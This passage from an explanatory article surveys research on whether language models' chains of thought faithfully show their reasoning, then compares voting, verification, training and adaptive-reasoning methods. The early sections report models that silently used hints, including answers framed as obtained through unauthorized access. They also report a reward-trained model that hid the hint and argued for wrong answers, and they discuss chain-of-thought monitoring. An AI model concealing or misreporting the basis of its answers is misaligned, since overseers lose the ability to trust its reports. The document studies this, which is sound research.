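Anthropic summarizes a similar test that its researchers, Chen and colleagues (2025), ran on reasoning models. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option, or invented metadata containing an answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the more troubling hints, such as an answer the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

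The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training Claude with reinforcement learning on hard mathematics and programming problems raised the mention rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose them on over 99% of prompts, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often argued that the wrong answer was right.

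These rates depend heavily on how they are measured. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, nearly twice the earlier figure, but the two studies used different questions, versions of the hints and ways of classifying the chains. What a user learns also depends on whether they see the reasoning or only the final answer. A keyword search in the same study found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers.

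A model can also leave its own reasoning out of a later explanation. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted sentences, such as one about avoiding Lincoln, into reasoning traces. The inserted text changed the answers a great deal. But R1's explanations disclosed the inserted reason in only 5% of cases when it was extreme, and in 35% when it was plausible.

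### Cutting the chain short or adding mistakes

Another approach is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests. They cut its chains off after each sentence and made it answer from what was left. Separately, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest of the chain.

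In one problem, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. In its original chain, the model multiplied the two percentages and got the right answer, 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the chain clearly affected the answer.

The table shows roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over every point where the researchers cut the chain of thought or inserted a mistake. The last column shows the gain in accuracy from a chain of thought, in percentage points.

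| Test | Changed by cutting (%) | Changed by a mistake (%) | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 44 | 52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 26 | 31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 12 | 21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12 | 23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 11 | 20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 7 | 15 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 5 | 11 | 2.3 |
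| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 2 | 7 | 0.8 |

The model relied on its chain of thought for algebra but barely used it for easy science questions, where it was right 96% of the time without one. Relying on the chain didn't always help much. On LogiQA, the chain changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

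More capable models relied on their chains less. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. On sums of two to 16 numbers, larger models relied on their chains less, and models relied on them more when the sums were harder. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports a related pattern on knowledge questions, where models relied more on their chains in languages with fewer resources, at least when the test added mistakes to the chains or paraphrased them.

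Lanham and colleagues also had another model reword the chains of thought to test whether the exact wording carried hidden information. Accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence that it didn't.

These tests measure whether a model uses its chain, which is only part of faithfulness. A model that detects a planted mistake and answers correctly will look as if it ignored its chain. Reasoning that comes after the model has chosen an answer (post-hoc reasoning) may still give the true reasons for that answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that the chain made no difference mostly on questions where the model had a strong initial belief, while unfaithful explanations were more common where its belief was weak.

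### The same answer to opposite questions

Planted hints and edited chains are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer should be yes, and asked 15 models each question ten times.

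Gemini 2.5 Flash often answered no both when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and when asked the reverse. For the first question, it argued correctly that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere. For the second, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each argument may look reasonable alone, but a model that followed the first would have answered yes to the second question.

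The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points less accurate on one question than on the other and the errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget.

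Ambiguous questions could account for the lowest rates, but the rates for the worst models are too high to explain this way. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the questions are still ambiguous after stricter filtering, which lowered the range of rates from 3.2–19.6% in earlier versions of the study.

Alternatively, the order of the names may change which facts a model recalls. It might recall one release date for a film when the film comes first and a different date when it comes second. Its chain would then accurately show how it reached its answer, even if a fact it recalled was wrong. Among models with enough unfaithful pairs to compare, a median of 52% of those pairs involved changed facts but no change of argument, so faulty recall could explain many of them. In a median of 18%, the model used the same facts and changed only its argument, which faulty recall can't explain.

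### When does a model settle on its answer?

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) looked more closely at whether models settle on an answer before they write the reasoning. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Nine of the ten correct responses came with reasoning on, so reasoning helped in a few cases at most. But wrong answers to one question don't show when the model settled on them, and Jo's attempt to read the answer from the model's internal state was small and preliminary.

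Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this more systematically with five small models and four kinds of two-choice question. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal state just before the chain of thought began. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where guessing gives 0.5. The scores were at least 0.99 on anachronisms and on whether social behaviour is acceptable, and 0.81 to 0.96 on sports. They were only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where a chain of thought tended to help most.

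Even when an answer is predictable, the model may have used the chain to reach it, because good reasoning about an easy question also leads to a predictable answer. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed the internal state towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This flipped many answers and, in the bigger models, far more than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. In one case, the model supported its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases, it wrote true facts and then a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Because the researchers pushed at every token, the experiment shows that this part of the state affects the answer, but not that the answer was final before the chain began. On anachronisms, where models barely needed a chain, a misleading chain still reversed more than half of the answers.

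Much larger reasoning models also seem to settle on an answer early when questions are easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B by comparing how well a probe and another language model reading the trace could predict the final answer as the trace progressed. On MMLU, the probe could usually predict the answer near the start, long before the reading model could. On the harder GPQA Diamond, the probe and the reading model both began near chance and improved together, especially for R1. Smaller models settled later on MMLU than the full-size R1 did.

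In one MMLU trace, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence in its prediction was over 90% from the beginning, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all the options three times. In another, about Python, the probe's prediction was wrong until R1 noted that the question specified Python 3. Steps in which R1 reconsidered or backtracked were about twice as common when the probe's confidence had not been high throughout. Such steps therefore often reflect real uncertainty, though they didn't reliably occur when the probe's prediction changed.

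Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that a model's answer often settles abruptly, in a single sentence of its reasoning. They stopped three reasoning models after each sentence and made them answer. Gemma 4's answer typically settled after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B's after 43 to 68%. The text before this point affected the answer much more than the text after it. GPT-OSS kept its answer 61% of the time when they changed a fifth of the numbers in the earlier text and gave it only that text, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers in the later text and left the earlier text intact.

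Scalena and colleagues concluded that when a model commits to an answer depends more on the model than on the question's difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a strong effect of difficulty. Much of this disagreement may arise because Scalena and colleagues dropped every question that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, and early commitment is most likely on those questions. Their results also don't show that the text after a model commits is useless. A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, but a similar check might catch an error in another trace.

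Committing to an answer early does the most harm when the answer is wrong. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had settled on the wrong option by the middle of its chain of thought in 34% of its errors on image questions.

Making a model answer early can make it seem committed to an answer when it isn't. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), repeated early answers agreed with each other in 679 of 684 traces, half the time within the first tenth of the trace. Those answers were right only 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the models finished. The early questions apparently forced the models to answer before they had finished reasoning.

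### Does leaving something out make a chain unfaithful?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) uses such evidence to argue that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a chain can be incomplete without being unfaithful. A network combines many influences at once, and a short text can't list them all.

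When the hint test was repeated on three small models, at least 80% of the chains didn't mention the hint that had changed the answer. But replacing those chains with three dots often changed the answer again, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. The chains had therefore contributed to the answers, even though they didn't mention the hint.

The researchers also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the chain. Let *q* be the question without the hint and *b* the hinted answer. Let *c* be the chain that the model writes without the hint, and *c*ₕ the one that it writes with the hint. The effect through the chain is

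$$p(b \mid q, c_h) - p(b \mid q, c)$$

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.10 after its ordinary chain, and 0.45 when that chain is replaced with one written while the hint was in the prompt. The hint is absent from the prompt in both cases, so the new chain accounts for the 35-point rise. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three tests, so the chains evidently influenced the answers.

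This is a good response to the objection that the chain does nothing, but it is weaker against the claim that the chain misleads. When a chain presents a professor's opinion as an independent argument, it affects the answer but doesn't show where the answer came from.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains per question. With the professor hint, at least one of 16 chains from Gemma 3 mentioned the hint nearly 90% of the time. If every chain had the same chance of mentioning it, a 13% chance would be enough to produce this result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. A user who reads one chain would usually not learn about the hint. For the small models, extra samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or visual marks. The language model that judged whether chains mentioned the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. However, the results of the other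 tests still held when the researchers kept only chains with no words from the hint.

When a question is hard, a reader may need to know whether the model could have reached the answer without the written steps. Experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by the evaluation group METR (2025), suggest that chains might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR compares a chain to a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning, rather than treating it as a full account of the model's reasons. A model that needs the scratchpad to multiply large numbers has to write down some of the work, even if it leaves out why it chose the method. Anthropic also acknowledges that its hint questions were too easy to require a chain, and that a model's reasoning might be harder to hide on tasks that do require one.

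Even on hard problems, a correct answer doesn't guarantee a valid derivation. Arcuschin and colleagues examined the reasoning behind correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning found a solution for *n* = 1, tried a single set of numbers for *n* = 2, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger *n*. The answer, *n* = 1, is right, but the text contains no such examination. When the researchers showed Claude the same step in a new conversation, it answered that the step was invalid. They found fewer such shortcuts in reasoning models, and recommend using chains of thought to discount unreliable answers more than to certify correct ones.

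## How can useful text be kept and harmful text dropped?

A single chain of thought may lead a model to the right answer or away from it, and a reader often can't tell which from the text alone. Developers can sample several chains and compare their answers. They can also check the statements in the text, train the model to write more useful ones, or have it answer directly when it doesn't need to reason in writing first.

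### Voting on the answer

Self-consistency takes the most common final answer from several sampled chains of thought. If *aᵢ* is the answer at the end of chain *i*, and there are *m* chains, the result is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if chain *i* gave the answer *a* and as 0 otherwise.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought per question and took a majority vote on the final answer. PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% with one greedy chain to 74.4% with the vote. On CommonsenseQA it rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%.

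Voting works when wrong answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 18, and a model reaches it in two chains out of five:

| Errors | Answers from five chains | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 18, 26, 18, 14, 20 | 18 |
| Shared | 18, 26, 18, 26, 26 | 26 |

The model is right 40% of the time in both rows. If every chain has a 40% chance of being right and no two wrong answers match, a vote over five chains is right about 71% of the time, with ties broken at random. If all the wrong answers are the same, the vote is right only about 32% of the time. As more chains are added, the first figure approaches 100% and the second approaches zero.

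Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per question from two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, then measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, the rate rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and on MATH-500, voting among the sampled answers removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning.

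A method can raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on many questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models from before the reasoning era answer each GPQA Diamond question 64 times. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama 3 8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

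Agreement among the chains didn't show which questions to leave out of the vote. Even on the questions where each model's chains agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

Weighting each vote by the model's confidence hasn't helped either. Wang and colleagues got 74.1% on GSM8K with weights based on probability, about the same as with unweighted votes. Althoubi compared weighted with plain voting in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and found no reliable improvement in any of them. This casts doubt on methods such as self-talk, which choose the single answer the model is most confident in.

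Asking different models might seem to avoid shared errors, but they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how little correlated votes add. If the correlation between any two votes is *γ*, then *n* votes have about as stable an average as

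$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten.

Voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters, and its cost grows with the number of chains.

### Checking the statements

A vote looks only at final answers, so it can't remove a false statement that every chain contains. Checking the statements themselves might.

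The easiest checker to use is the model that wrote the text. Models often reject their own false claims when asked about them in a new session. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a method. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in the draft, answers them without seeing the draft, and then revises. When asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, so the revised list left her out.

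The researchers tested the method with Llama 65B on 56 questions of this kind. The average number of false names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. When the model answered the test questions in the same prompt as the draft, an average of 0.98 false names per answer remained, which suggests that it partly repeated its own errors.

The method needs several extra prompts per answer, and it can't catch an error that the model makes every time. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model that checks itself without outside information may confirm its own errors.

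Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to do such a check before every answer, and to abstain if their first and second answers disagreed. The researchers left false first answers out of the training objective to avoid teaching them as facts. On TriviaQA, Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers fell by 12.3 percentage points, from 22.0% to 9.7% of the questions, and its right answers fell by 2.7 points, from 77.0% to 74.3%. This is a net benefit if a wrong answer does more than about 22% as much harm as a right one does good.

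Search can catch errors that the model would repeat. In the method of Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckRLM*, a second model checks the reasoning while the first is still writing it:

1. The reasoning model writes a paragraph.
2. The second model lists the factual claims in it that bear on the question.
3. A program searches a document collection for the question and for each claim, and keeps the top three results for each search.
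4. The second model corrects any false claims in the paragraph and changes as little else as possible.
5. The reasoning model continues from the corrected paragraph.

One question was when the director of the film *Slap Her... She's French* was born. The reasoning model QwQ-32B dated the film to the 1980s and suggested David Zucker as its director. The checker changed the date to 2002 and the director to Melanie Mayron. QwQ then gave Mayron's birth date as July 21, 1968, and the checker corrected it to October 20, 1952.

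A check at the end of the trace failed on the same question. By then QwQ had already chosen the wrong director, Jim Abrahams, so the searches were about him. The checker found the right director's name but not her birth date, and the model answered "1965".

The table shows results for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. The F1 score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the accepted answer, and 100 is a perfect match.

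| Method | F1 | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without search | 34.6 | 911 | 1.8 |
| One search before reasoning | 46.4 | 1,684 | 4.0 |
| Searches during reasoning (Search-o1) | 71.4 | 2,009 | 3.9 |
| Check after reasoning | 60.2 | 1,487 | 2.9 |
| Checks during reasoning | 73.4 | 1,364 | 3.3 |

Checking during reasoning more than doubled the score but used 50% more tokens and 83% more time than reasoning without search. However, most of the gain probably comes from the new information rather than from removing false statements. QwQ had only guessed at a director before the checker supplied the right one, and Search-o1, which looks things up without correcting the trace, scored only two points lower.

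The result also depends on the checker. The score was 65.5 with a 14-billion-parameter checker instead of a 70-billion-parameter one. The checker has instructions to leave a paragraph unchanged if the search finds nothing relevant, so false claims about obscure subjects can remain.

Checking every sentence of a long trace can be too expensive even for researchers. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) labels false sentences in traces without web search, citing the cost. When the answer has to come from a given passage, a program can compare the model's text with that passage. Ye and Durrett used this kind of comparison to correct or discount answers.

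### Training the generator

Checking adds work to every question. Training adds it once, by rewarding the generator for text that leads to correct answers.

An early example is Rainier, a 770-million-parameter model that writes knowledge statements for commonsense questions. Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022), in *Rainier*, first trained it to imitate statements from a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, then continued with reinforcement learning. The answerer, a version of UnifiedQA, stayed fixed. Let *m*(*q*) be the answerer's score for the right option minus its score for the best wrong option, and *m*(*q*, *k*) the same difference when it also reads the statement *k*. The reward is

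$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh m(q, k) - \tanh m(q)\right]$$

The function tanh squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. A statement that moves the difference from −2 to 2 makes a wrong answer right, and the reward is 0.96. If a statement moves the difference from 2 to 3, the answer was already right and the reward is only 0.02. A penalty for drifting too far from the imitation stage kept the statements readable.

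Average accuracy on five of the training tests was 55.1% without statements, 57.0% with statements from Rainier after imitation alone, 59.5% with GPT-3's, and 60.4% with the fully trained Rainier's. On four tests that Rainier had not trained on, its statements raised accuracy from 39.6% to 41.5%, but GPT-3's raised it to 45.0%. The smaller model's advantage over its teacher therefore didn't carry over to new kinds of question. Rainier's statements also helped other answering models, so it hadn't merely learned what worked for a single model.

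Such a reward favours useful text, even if it is false. For a riddle whose answer is garlic, Rainier wrote "Garlic is a strong-smelling food". The false statement that garlic is the only food with a smell would have received the same reward if it had changed the scores by the same amount. Three experts checked a sample of Rainier's statements, including 420 that had turned a wrong answer into a right one and 246 that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. They judged 64% of the sample true and 25% false.

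Ma and Hewitt applied the same idea to a reasoning model in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, the paper that also tested the "think step-by-step" instruction. GPT-OSS-20B wrote both a reasoning trace and an answer to each TriviaQA question. Its reward, which did not depend on the trace, was 1 for an exact match with an accepted answer, 0.5 if its answer merely contained one, and 0 otherwise, with a small deduction for bad formatting.

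For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned another copy on the original model's traces that had ended in correct answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the first four tests, a language model picked out the final answer, and a program checked whether that text contained an accepted answer.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned on correct traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
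| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA (several facts) | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.5 |

Reinforcement learning helped more than fine-tuning, but most of the benefit was on the kind of question used in training. The SimpleQA gain was not statistically significant. Under exact matching, the TriviaQA score rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that larger gain probably comes from the model learning to give short answers in the expected form.

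It is less clear that the model learned to write better traces. They grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and the researchers saw no consistent improvement in the reasoning. When training corrected an answer, the new trace often just named the right answer sooner. The reward covers the whole output, so training may have improved the model's guesses as much as its use of text. A developer who also wants true traces would have to reward true facts directly. The results of Gekhman and colleagues support this approach.

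### Choosing when to reason

When a model would answer correctly without reasoning, skipping the reasoning is safest and uses the fewest tokens. Current systems let either the user or a program make this choice. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a specialized AI chip, GPT-5 has sent each request to either a fast model or a reasoning model since 2025, and OpenAI's reasoning models accept effort settings from "none" to "max". The same paper reports that raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, while using about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

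*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to automate the choice without extra training. A prompt can tell the model to decide for itself how much to reason. A router can judge the question's difficulty and then pick a mode. Or the model can start without reasoning and switch to reasoning if its token probabilities show uncertainty. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics, science and programming tests, with output tokens per question, in thousands, in brackets.

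| Model | Always reason | Never reason | Prompt | Router | Switch when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9 (16.4) | 42.4 (5.5) | 47.6 (12.4) | 44.1 (14.3) | 45.8 (21.2) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.4 (19.7) | 24.5 (0.8) | 32.9 (4.0) | 29.2 (9.1) | 36.8 (20.4) |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 51.5 (13.5) | 27.0 (0.9) | 46.3 (8.2) | 39.2 (7.4) | 43.9 (10.0) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.4 (3.2) | 63.7 (1.7) | 74.7 (3.3) | 68.9 (2.7) | 75.8 (4.2) |
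| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.9 (8.9) | 72.3 (2.4) | 80.8 (7.4) | 77.8 (7.4) | 74.5 (10.3) |

The researchers call the prompt a "win-win" that raises accuracy and saves tokens. It did both for Qwen3.5-9B and Kimi-K2.5, but GPT-OSS and Seed-OSS scored 3.5 and 5.2 points lower than when they always reasoned. Choosing whether to reason on each question can beat always or never reasoning if each question goes to the mode that handles it better, though the added prompt may also have improved the answers directly. Even in the "never reason" mode, Qwen3.5-9B wrote 5,500 tokens on average, so it must often have written out steps.

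In *DART* (2026), the model first writes two quick answers without reasoning. If they match, the program accepts the answer. Otherwise, the model reasons, with a token budget that depends on how uncertain the two answers were. This cut reasoning tokens by 32 to 73% and kept or improved accuracy in most tests. Like voting, the method can fail because the answers can match on a wrong answer.

Researchers can also train a model to choose how much to reason. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to begin each response with a token that selects no, short or long reasoning. The model stayed close to its original accuracy on MATH-500 and used 76% fewer tokens on the easier GSM8K problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a similar method, *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026), used 46.2% fewer tokens on mathematics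 tests and was 4.1% more accurate.

In such training, a reward for brevity discourages the long traces that hard problems need, a conflict that *ADaPT* (2026) identifies in several methods. Skipping reasoning too often also lowers accuracy. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) routes questions by the probability that a model assigns to starting a short answer. Overall accuracy on MATH-500 was 83.8% when 62 of the 500 problems got short answers and 82.2% when 155 did.

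When problems are hard, a model may need to reason on all of them. The model in *When2Think* (2026) could skip reasoning but used it on every problem from the AIME competition, and most of its improvement came from controlling the length of its reasoning.

### Testing on your own questions

Published results may not hold for a different set of questions, but anyone with a few hundred questions and known answers can test whether they do.

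1. **Get direct answers.** Turn reasoning off, ask for only the answer, and read some outputs to make sure that they contain no steps. Run this twice, because some answers will change by chance.
2. **Get answers with reasoning.** Keep the model and the wording of the question the same, and record the cost, including the reasoning tokens.
3. **Spend the same amount on repeated direct answers.** Suppose an output token costs five times as much as an input token. A question of 200 tokens with a 20-token answer then costs 200 + 5 × 20 = 300 units. If reasoning brings the output to 1,160 tokens, the cost is 200 + 5 × 1,160 = 6,000 units, which pays for 20 direct answers. Take a majority vote over them.
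4. **Compare the methods question by question.** Count the answers that each method fixed and the answers that it broke, relative to the first direct run.

With 300 questions, the results might look like this:

| Method | Right | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 210 | – | – | – |
| Reasoning | 225 | 40 | 25 | +15 |
| Vote over 20 direct answers | 219 | 12 | 3 | +9 |

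McNemar's test, which Ma and Hewitt also used, uses only the answers that changed. If a method made no real difference, fixes and breaks would be equally likely. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would then occur by chance about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 40 to 25 about 8%. So the evidence that voting helps is stronger here, although its net gain is smaller. The same test can show whether reasoning beats voting if it is applied to the questions that only one of the two got right.

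If most of the 25 broken answers come from one kind of question, such as questions the model should have declined, it may be best to turn reasoning off for that kind and keep it on for the rest. Any such rule needs testing on new questions, because a pattern found by searching through the results may be a coincidence. Bahuguna formed hypotheses on 47 questions and tested them on the other 151.
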